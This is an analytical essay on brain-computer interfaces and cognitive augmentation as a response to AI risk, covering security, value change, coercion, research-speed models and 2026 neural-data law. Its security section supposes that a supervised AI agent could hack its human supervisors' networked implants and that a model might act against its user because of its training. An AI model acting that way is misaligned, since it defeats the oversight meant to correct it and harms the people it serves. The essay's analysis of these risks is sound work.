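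*The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, a review, reports the fair counterargument that a language model gives users more control over their words, because decoding without one is still so inaccurate that they often can't say what they mean. This is convincing for someone who has lost the ability to speak, but less so for a supervisor with a working voice, whose unaided "no" is already close to perfectly reliable.

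The general safeguard is to make users confirm the few messages that can do serious harm. Designers have to limit confirmation to these messages because it takes time, and people who confirm every message soon stop reading them.

### Security

Brain implants used to be chips built for one medical function. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) says newer ones increasingly resemble personal computers, with software updates, local storage and real-time data transmission. The United States regulates them in its strictest class of medical device, but the paper finds that even these rules are struggling to keep up with devices that someone can access and change remotely.

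*When Certificates Fail* (2026) cites a survey that sorts possible threats to brain-computer interfaces by the stage they affect, from recording and processing the signal to transmitting it, classifying it and returning feedback to the user. Other studies have shown that small disturbances added to scalp recordings can make the software misclassify them. Data from the device can also reveal who the user is, or something about their health or mental state. These findings show that attacks are possible but give little indication of how often anyone will attempt them. So few people have implants that attackers have had little to gain.

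*When Certificates Fail* adds that a model can work against its user's welfare without an attacker, because of what its training rewarded. The division between security and alignment matters less for an augmented supervisor, because the attacker might be the AI system under supervision. An agent that can break into Hugging Face is the kind of system that would need a supervisor, and a networked implant would give it one more computer to break into. Many supervisors might also use the same model of implant. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn, in a passage about uploaded minds, that one flaw in widely used software could quickly affect a very large number of victims. A flaw in a shared implant could likewise produce a common-cause failure across the whole supervising staff.

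Signs of tampering would include commands that match no recorded brain activity and software that differs from the version the maker approved. Investigators can look for both only if the implant keeps a log that an intruder can't rewrite.

Even a perfect log might not settle who is to blame. Erler and Müller want manufacturers to be liable when a faulty device does harm and the user clearly bears no responsibility. But they doubt that users are automatically fully responsible for a harmful command just because it originated in their brain. They doubt this even more when the device has write access, since it might have stimulated the user just before the command.

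The most effective protection is to keep the implant off the network and allow updates only through physical contact in a clinic. Faults would then take longer to repair, because every user would need an appointment. The restriction also conflicts with augmentation, because heavy computing has to happen outside the skull, and anyone who wants a large AI model's help has to connect to a computer elsewhere, usually in a data centre.

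### Changed values

Warwick suggests that cyborgs might develop "cyborg values". A user could come to want different things even if the device worked as designed and no attacker or misaligned AI system was involved.

Deep brain stimulation has occasionally changed patients' behavior in harmful ways, at least for a time. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who became violent on the second day after his operation. He attacked medical staff and his own family, and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His doctors found that the aggression rose and fell with the strength of the stimulation, and they controlled it with medication. The article also mentions patients with Parkinson's disease who became pathological gamblers.

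The wider evidence is mixed. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease* reports that some patients developed addictive behaviour after surgery, probably because an electrode was in the wrong place or because doctors had not reduced their dopamine medication enough. Other patients lost such behaviour. A 12-month study found no significant long-term difference between patients who had surgery and those who did not. Stimulation can evidently change what people want, but not predictably enough for anybody to steer a population with it.

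Not every change is a harm. Five of the 18 people interviewed about stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder reported a stronger sex drive, and they disagreed about whether that was good. It is hard to decide whether to judge a change by the person's values before the operation or after it. A practical compromise is to ask people beforehand which commitments they would be alarmed to lose, and to have a relative or friend check on these later. The user's own satisfaction is poor evidence, because someone whose values have changed will usually be content with the new ones.

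Reversibility is the natural safeguard. Doctors can switch off a stimulator at once and remove most electrodes surgically, but the brain may have changed in the meantime. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* warns that a long-running loop between AI and brain could rewire neural circuits. The brain changes after five days of using a robotic thumb faded within a week, but nobody has comparable figures for years of use. A cautious programme would therefore schedule regular periods without the device and test whether the person returns to their earlier self, though users would lose the device's help for weeks at a time.

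On the social side, Bostrom worries that people who outsource their skills to modules will outcompete those who refuse. A person could then be free to remove a module but unable to compete without it, like an accountant who would rather work without a computer. Each replacement would also look reasonable, because the module would do its job better than the person had.

His conclusion that such people would eventually experience nothing is speculation about a distant technology, and people who gave up mental arithmetic for calculators seem to be as conscious as ever. The competitive pressure is much more plausible, since it has already spread many tools that some of their users would rather not have. An individual can't remove that pressure by choosing a reversible device. Only a rule that applied to all the competitors could do that, and they would all have to give up whatever the module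 could have done for them.

### Augmented people as a hazard

The argument about misaligned AI also applies to a person whose device avoids every fault described so far and makes them much more capable. If intelligence does not guarantee good goals in a machine, it doesn't guarantee them in a person either, and augmentation would make a person with bad goals better at achieving them.

Sotala and Yampolskiy cite some research suggesting that therapy does not reform psychopaths and may even make them more dangerous, because they use the social skills they learn there to manipulate people. Another researcher they cite is more optimistic about such treatment, so the finding is contested, but it is still a reason not to assume that people who understand others better will treat them better.

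People could create this danger without intending harm. niplav observes that if building misaligned AI threatens humanity, then many very intelligent researchers are doing something they would reject on reflection. On this view, they lack something like wisdom, which an implant that raised only intelligence would not supply. niplav also considers the possibility that wisdom is not a separate quality and that these researchers have merely not met or not absorbed the arguments. More intelligence would then help, since people could take in more information and engage with the arguments faster. Nobody has tested which is right. Researchers could start by measuring, in any trial of cognitive enhancement, whether participants become better at noticing their own mistakes and changing their minds as well as at solving problems.

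A strong form of augmentation would probably reach a few people first. niplav lists two ways this could go wrong even if those people are decent. Power might corrupt them, or they might gain insights into reality that undermine the concepts their values depend on. For example, someone whose morality rests on a religious belief may not know what to value after losing that belief. People of ordinary intelligence already go through such crises.

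Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest combining cognitive enhancement with moral enhancement, meaning technology that gives people better motives. This would address the problem directly if it existed in a reliable form. But somebody would have to decide which motives are better and install them in other people's brains, which is the kind of power the proposal is meant to guard against.

Defenders of augmentation reply that an augmented human at least starts from human values. This is their best argument, and niplav partly accepts it, describing superintelligent human brains as dangerous but less so than the alternative. Engineers have to specify or train an AI system's goals, and may end up with goals no person would recognise. Even a selfish person usually cares about some other people, understands what suffering is and needs breathable air.

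The reply establishes a better starting point, but three things limit its argument. Human values include the ambitions of dictators, whom other people could resist partly because the dictators were no cleverer than they were. Stimulation or competition can later change the values. And the more of the thinking a machine does, the less the human origin of the whole system helps predict where it will end up. The argument is strongest for modest augmentation, where the person still does most of the thinking, but modest augmentation also adds the least to anyone's power.

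Letting nobody act alone is a safeguard that works for ordinary people, and it would work here too. Important decisions could require agreement from two augmented people, whose devices come from different makers, and one person with no device. The three would decide more slowly than a single augmented person, and far more slowly than an AI system. The person with no device would also have to understand a proposal well enough to refuse it, so the other two could only go ahead with proposals they were able to explain.

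## How to judge whether augmentation lowers total risk

Requiring several people to agree can restrain an augmented person, but it doesn't show whether the world is safer once thousands of people have the technology. Augmentation could work well for every user and still raise total risk, for instance if most users used their new ability to build more powerful AI. Total risk depends on who gets the technology, what work they do with it, and what the same money could have achieved elsewhere.

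### Augmented researchers and a halt to AI development

*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* rejects a race with AI but proposes that augmented people help find a way out of the danger. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a plan in which humanity would first shut down frontier AI development. People more intelligent than anyone alive today would then work out how to build a superintelligence that reliably pursues good goals.

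The page argues that today's researchers can't tell a real solution to this problem from one that only feels convincing. Alchemists had the same difficulty and the world survived their mistakes, but a mistake about superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. Einstein worked out general relativity by thinking hard about very little evidence. People somewhat more intelligent than him might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't.

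AI companies hope AI systems will do this research instead. The supplement argues that a system able to solve a problem the best human scientists can't solve would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Modestly augmented humans would at least start with ordinary human motives.

The plan needs many such people, with years or decades to work. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, tsvibt, a forum writer who works on raising human intelligence, sets the target at seven standard deviations above the average. That corresponds to an IQ of 205, far above anything the tests can measure. On a normal distribution, about one person in a trillion is that able, so a population of eight billion probably contains none.

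Few supporters of this plan expect implants to get anyone there. tsvibt calls BCIs "weaksauce" because engineers don't know what a computer could usefully calculate for neurons. tsvibt finds it more promising to connect distant parts of the brain to each other, since neurons can learn to use new connections, but a major effect would probably take over a million of them. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record. tsvibt prefers creating children from cells with many gene variants linked to high IQ, which might add 50 points or more. A 50-point gain would make an otherwise average child about one in 2,000, still far short of one in a trillion.

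The best argument that augmentation would help is therefore an argument for genetics, and it gives little support to companies that make implants. Genetics is also slow. A commenter on an essay by tsvibt guesses that, with enough money, the method could be technically ready in five to ten years. Someone replying to *New cause area*, a 2026 appeal to donors to fund such work, points out that a child born today won't be a researcher for 20 to 25 years. Together, these figures put the first augmented researchers between about 2051 and 2061.

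Implants could avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up, but their advocates also expect to have little time. *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 forum post, gives rough guesses of about 15 years until people could upgrade their minds and about six until they lose control of AI. One reply put the chance of an upgrade within 15 years at essentially zero. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, thinks augmentation couldn't keep people competitive with AI for long, so it would have to help by improving early decisions, such as those about making the first AGI safe.

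### Whether AI builders would gain as much

The main objection to the plan is that people who build AI can use the same technology. niplav concludes that if interfaces raise intelligence but not wisdom, and everybody can get them, the expected benefit is zero. Bain, McCay and Singh also suggest, in *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?*, that better devices will produce more brain data and better models of the brain, which AI researchers could then use.

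A simple model shows how much depends on the halt. Suppose that, at today's pace, safety research needs S years to solve its problem and capability research, the work that makes AI more powerful, needs C years to produce a system dangerous enough to require the solution. Augmentation makes safety research s times as fast and capability research c times as fast, and a halt holds capability research back for p years while safety research continues. The solution comes first if:

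S/s < p + C/c

Suppose the safety solution would take 30 years (S) and the dangerous system 10 (C). Without augmentation or a halt to work on the dangerous system, the solution comes 20 years too late. If augmentation doubles the speed of both, the solution takes 15 years and the dangerous system 5, so the solution still comes 10 years too late. tsvibt's *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues, without these numbers, that if safety research is losing, speeding up both sides equally only brings the loss forward. Augmentation becomes useful when combined with a halt, because the halt would need to last more than 10 years instead of more than 20.

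This assumes the augmented researchers are ready on the first day. If they take 25 years to arrive, ordinary researchers will already have done 25 of the 30 years' work, and doubling the speed of the rest saves only 2.5 years. If the problem would take ordinary researchers 100 years, the same doubling saves 37.5 years. Slow augmentation is therefore worth waiting for mainly if the problem is extremely hard, as the supplement assumes.

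A long wait has its own dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to put the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something similarly permanent) from engineered pandemics and other new technologies at about 8 per cent this century. If that risk were spread evenly, a 30-year halt would expose humanity to about 2.4 percentage points of it before an aligned AI system could help. That risk matters, but it is comparatively small if the danger from AI is anywhere near as large as the supplement claims.

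### Does safety research gain more from intelligence?

Defenders of augmentation reply that it wouldn't speed up capabilities and safety research equally. McAleese, following Bostrom, suggests that engineers could reach superintelligence by trial and error, while making it safe may require foresight, planning and mathematical ability. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) adds that people trying to build AGI can learn from many failures, but those trying to make it safe may get only one attempt. Safety research would then depend more on theory, because a failed experiment could be fatal.

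The size of this advantage depends on how much of the work is limited by thinking. If a fraction q of a field's time depends on the ability of its researchers, and augmentation makes that part k times as fast, the whole field becomes faster by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − q) + q/k)

Suppose that thinking takes up 80 per cent of safety research but only 40 per cent of capability research, where people often wait for computers. If augmentation triples the speed of thinking, safety research becomes 2.1 times as fast and capability research 1.4 times. In the example with 30 and 10 years, safety research needed a speed-up more than three times as large as that of capability research to finish first without a halt. Even infinitely fast thinking would make safety research only 5 times as fast and capability research 1.7 times, so both would finish at the same time.

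Nobody has measured these fractions, and the case for a high fraction in safety research is mixed. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* says a lot of the work looks like normal science, with experiments whose results people can evaluate. Only some of it is conceptual work, where people have little to rely on except their own thinking. McAleese wants researchers to turn safety problems into concrete challenges they can solve by trial and error. If they succeed, safety research will need less foresight, and augmented researchers will have less of an advantage.

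The fraction for capability research varies too. tsvibt distinguishes large training runs, which depend heavily on money and hardware, from exploratory work on new kinds of AI, which depends on ideas. Augmentation would speed up exploratory work more. That work would also be harder for governments to regulate and could continue more easily during a halt, because it needs only ordinary computers and conversation. The reply about foresight is therefore fairly convincing when safety research is compared with large training runs, but it fails when the comparison is with exploratory work.

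The degree of augmentation also matters. tsvibt argues that many fairly clever people can work on AI capabilities in parallel and combine their results, whereas safety research has to proceed more in sequence and gains most from a few extremely able people. If so, a modest implant sold to millions would help capability research more than safety research. That outcome is worse than the one the supplement describes, and more likely for a commercial device.

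AI assistants could provide some evidence, since they already help both safety and capability researchers. A company could give the same assistant to some of its safety teams and some of its capability teams, and have outside experts judge how much faster those teams worked than teams without it.

A second part of the reply is that cleverer people would see the danger and stop. tsvibt compares them to someone who understands exponential growth well enough to be frightened by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. But a commenter on the second essay estimates that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 (half that, according to later replies) and observes that almost none of them work on AI risk. This is weak evidence against the claim, since most of those people have nothing to do with AI. The conduct of AI companies is stronger evidence that people can see the danger and carry on because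 their competitors will. Anthropic's chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown while his company went on training new models.

tsvibt also offers a "reversal test". Making people less intelligent would surely not lower the risk, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help. tsvibt admits that this isn't a proof, and the second essay supplies an answer to it: laws, schools and social norms have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change could weaken society's control over dangerous research even if a slow one would not.

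### Wisdom and better motives

Augmentation that raises intelligence faster than judgement could be worse than none. tsvibt compares this to a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. *We have to Upgrade* likewise calls for people to become wiser as they become more powerful, and its plan includes relief from trauma and fear.

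Developers will probably improve whatever they can measure, and they have tests for IQ but none for wisdom as a whole. They could, however, measure whether a researcher's confidence is justified, which is one part of wisdom. If the researcher gives each of 100 predictions a 90 per cent chance of being right, about 90 should come true. One hope in the supplement is that augmented researchers would lose their overconfidence, and a trial could check this by scoring their predictions before and after augmentation. Bad scores would be a clear warning, though good scores on questions that are settled quickly wouldn't guarantee good judgement about a superintelligence.

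tsvibt argues that intelligence would improve wisdom anyway, because judgement is itself a difficult mental task. That seems right for foreseeing consequences and much less so for caring about them. A tobacco executive who understood the health statistics better would not necessarily sell fewer cigarettes.

Moral enhancement would try to change people's motives, but a device that could make its user kinder could probably also make them more obedient. The supplement instead recommends selecting people who are already visibly altruistic and augmenting them slowly, in a well-designed institution. tsvibt thinks restricting access like this is mostly infeasible and ethically fraught. If tsvibt is right, the plan has to work with whatever motives the buyers or their parents have.

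### Who gets it, and who has to take it

Unequal early access to augmentation could divide people sharply. tsvibt guesses that producing one cell with a highly selected genome might cost about $100,000, which most families couldn't afford, even before the expense of turning that cell into a child. The first large group to benefit might know one another well, make the same mistakes and express the same opinions, and the public might trust them too much. They could mistakenly conclude that they should build AGI and persuade everyone else to let them.

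In tsvibt's view, broad access would have the opposite effect. Most people don't want anyone to build dangerous AI, so a technology that empowers everyone also strengthens the majority that would regulate the few who try. This depends on prices falling before the first users take control of important decisions.

Broad access can also turn into pressure. If augmented lawyers handled twice as many cases, a firm could pressure its staff to have the operation by setting targets that only augmented lawyers could meet. Soldiers have even less choice, because an army can give orders and keep its reasons secret, and the fear that an enemy is augmenting its own soldiers makes refusal look irresponsible. Soldiers may also depend on the army to maintain their implants for years after they leave. tsvibt worries that a government that forces people to accept augmentation might also force them to do AI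 research.

niplav notes that some writers on existential risk fear BCIs could help a totalitarian state last indefinitely. Dictatorships often fall because citizens rebel or officials turn against the leader. A state that could read hostile thoughts would find its opponents before they acted, and one that could also stimulate the brain might punish those thoughts or prevent the anger behind them. Nuclear weapons would deter invasion, so little would be left that could end the regime.

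Such devices wouldn't have to make dictatorships more common at first. If f is the yearly chance that a democracy becomes a dictatorship and r the yearly chance that a dictatorship ends, the long-run share of countries under dictatorship is:

share = f / (f + r)

If f is 0.5 per cent and r is 2 per cent, the share is 20 per cent. If devices cut r to 0.1 per cent, the share rises to 83 per cent, even though democracies fail no more often than before.

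Present technology is very far from this. Training a decoder requires the user's cooperation, which a prisoner could refuse. Monitoring a population would require surgery on millions of people, and cameras and phones already provide cheaper surveillance. The danger would become more serious if healthy people wore brain-reading devices every day for convenience, because a government could then demand the data without implanting anything.

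In the same comment on *We have to Upgrade*, Shulman also suggests that American and Chinese leaders could use a BCI to verify that each was telling the truth about an AGI treaty. This might reduce risk by making a halt easier to agree on, provided that both sides trusted the device and neither leader had learned to lie without being detected.

### When AI companies and interface companies share backers

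Musk controls both Neuralink and the company that makes Grok. Altman runs OpenAI and co-founded Merge Labs, in which OpenAI has invested. These men may believe that connecting more closely with machines will protect people, but they would profit from both the AI that poses the danger and the proposed remedy. If people believe everyone will soon be able to merge with AI, they have less reason to demand a slowdown.

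Shared ownership also affects who would use a successful device first. niplav imagines Neuralink building a strong lead and supplying its interfaces only to AI safety organisations, which would largely answer the objection that the technology helps capabilities research as well as safety research. But an owner who also has an AI company has a reason to supply its engineers too. Outsiders could judge his intentions by whether he committed in writing to giving independent safety researchers priority, and whether the device worked equally well with a competitor's AI.

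Commercial incentives do little to encourage work on increasing intelligence. *Not prosthetics* objects that every major neurotechnology company has narrow targets, such as moving a cursor, while expanding memory or general thinking would require far more detailed access to the brain. Investment in neurotechnology rose by 700 per cent between 2014 and 2021 (Smedley, 2025). Spending that money on medical devices is probably better for patients, but growth in medical devices does not mean growth in research on expanding memory or general thinking.

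### The rules in late 2026

No regulator is known to have approved a brain implant for healthy people who want greater ability. The United States has no specific ban on such implants, but a maker would need FDA approval because the legal definition of a medical device includes products meant to affect how the body works. The maker would have to show that the benefits outweigh the risks of surgery. Once an implant is on sale for patients, American doctors can generally use it for other purposes, so healthy people could receive it without any trial having tested it in healthy people. The FDA does not review most low-risk headbands sold for general wellness.

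When regulators decide whether to approve a device, they assess whether it is safe and effective for its user. They have no duty to consider whether thousands of users would speed up dangerous AI research.

American states have concentrated on privacy. Pluribus News (2026) counts five that have passed neural-data laws: Colorado and California in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, but it had not yet been signed. *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026) explains that most of these laws add neural data to the sensitive information that consumer privacy law already protects. Montana instead amended its genetic privacy law, according to LexisNexis' *Legislation Regulating Neural Data Picks Up Steam*.

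California's neural-data rule applies to measurements of the brain, the spinal cord and the nerves in the rest of the body. Consumers can limit a company's use of this data to what the product reasonably needs, Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) reports, but the rule excludes anything inferred from other sources. If an employer's software guessed a worker's mood from a headset's brain signals, the rule would apply to those signals, but it would not apply if the software guessed the same mood from her typing. Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* points out that a definition based instead on what data reveals about the mind could include almost anything.

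Enforcement also varies. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) lists bills in Illinois and Vermont that would let individuals sue. No federal law specifically covers neural data. Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) notes that the federal health privacy law covers data from medical care but not most data from consumer devices.

The state laws aim to protect the data and do not regulate the AI that might use it, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). They therefore neither require an interface to leave its user in charge nor limit what software may write to the brain. They also apply mainly to businesses, so they offer little protection against a government.

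Chile went further in principle, amending its constitution in 2021 to require that legislation protect brain activity and the information derived from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. These measures give people stronger protection against companies and the state, but they don't settle whether healthy people may have implants or whether augmented researchers may work on AI.

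In November 2025, UNESCO adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which covers devices from design to disposal and addresses companies as well as states. It asks governments to protect mental privacy, provide fair access to treatment and prevent misuse at work, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) also names surveillance, coercion and military use as risks. The Recommendation therefore addresses more of the dangers to society than the American laws do, but Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* stresses that it isn't legally binding.

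### What the same money and talent could do elsewhere

Augmentation research could be useful and still be a poor choice if something else reduced risk more for the same effort. niplav proposes comparing it with interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because interpretability could help in many situations and there is a lot of useful work to do on it. niplav doubts that brain-computer interfaces meet that standard. After collecting the arguments, niplav valued them about 1.5 times as highly as before, but admits to not having thought much about that number.

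Others have put numbers on the alternatives, but every one of them is a judgement.

| What the estimate concerns | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One year of safety research by the whole field | cuts AI risk by about 1 percentage point | McAleese assumes a 50% risk at the start and 50 years of steady progress |
| Strong augmentation in 40 years instead of 50 | cuts existential risk by "like a percentage point or something" | an advocate's guess in *New cause area* |
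| Making strong genetic augmentation technically possible within 5 to 10 years | costs $200 million to $1 billion | a guess in a comment under tsvibt's second essay |

If the first two guesses are right, bringing augmentation forward by ten years is worth about as much as one more year of safety research. A law that delayed dangerous AI by a year would be worth the same, because it would give safety researchers that extra year. If the third guess is also right, and $1 billion buys the ten years, augmentation is the better purchase only if an extra year's worth of safety research, or a year's delay, costs more than $1 billion. None of these guesses is about implants, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough to reverse the answer.

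Whatever these numbers turn out to be, a regulatory halt would help even if augmentation failed, because ordinary researchers would still have more time. Augmentation without a halt might help nobody, and even *New cause area* calls a pause the top priority. One person who replied to *We have to Upgrade* had begun a neuroscience doctorate in the hope of enhancing human intelligence, then left it for AI safety. They judged that the same effort would delay the loss of human control by more than it would speed up augmentation. That is also only a judgement, though a relatively informed one, and campaigners can spend a great deal on a law that never passes.

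Much of the money invested in augmentation wouldn't otherwise go to AI safety. Investors in Merge Labs, for example, probably wouldn't have funded safety researchers, so their investment takes little from the safety field unless it attracts people who would have worked there. Comparing augmentation with safety research matters most for donors and governments, who can fund either. Some skills also transfer more easily than others. A surgeon who is good at placing electrodes may have no equally useful job in AI safety, while a machine-learning researcher who builds decoders could move into one quickly.
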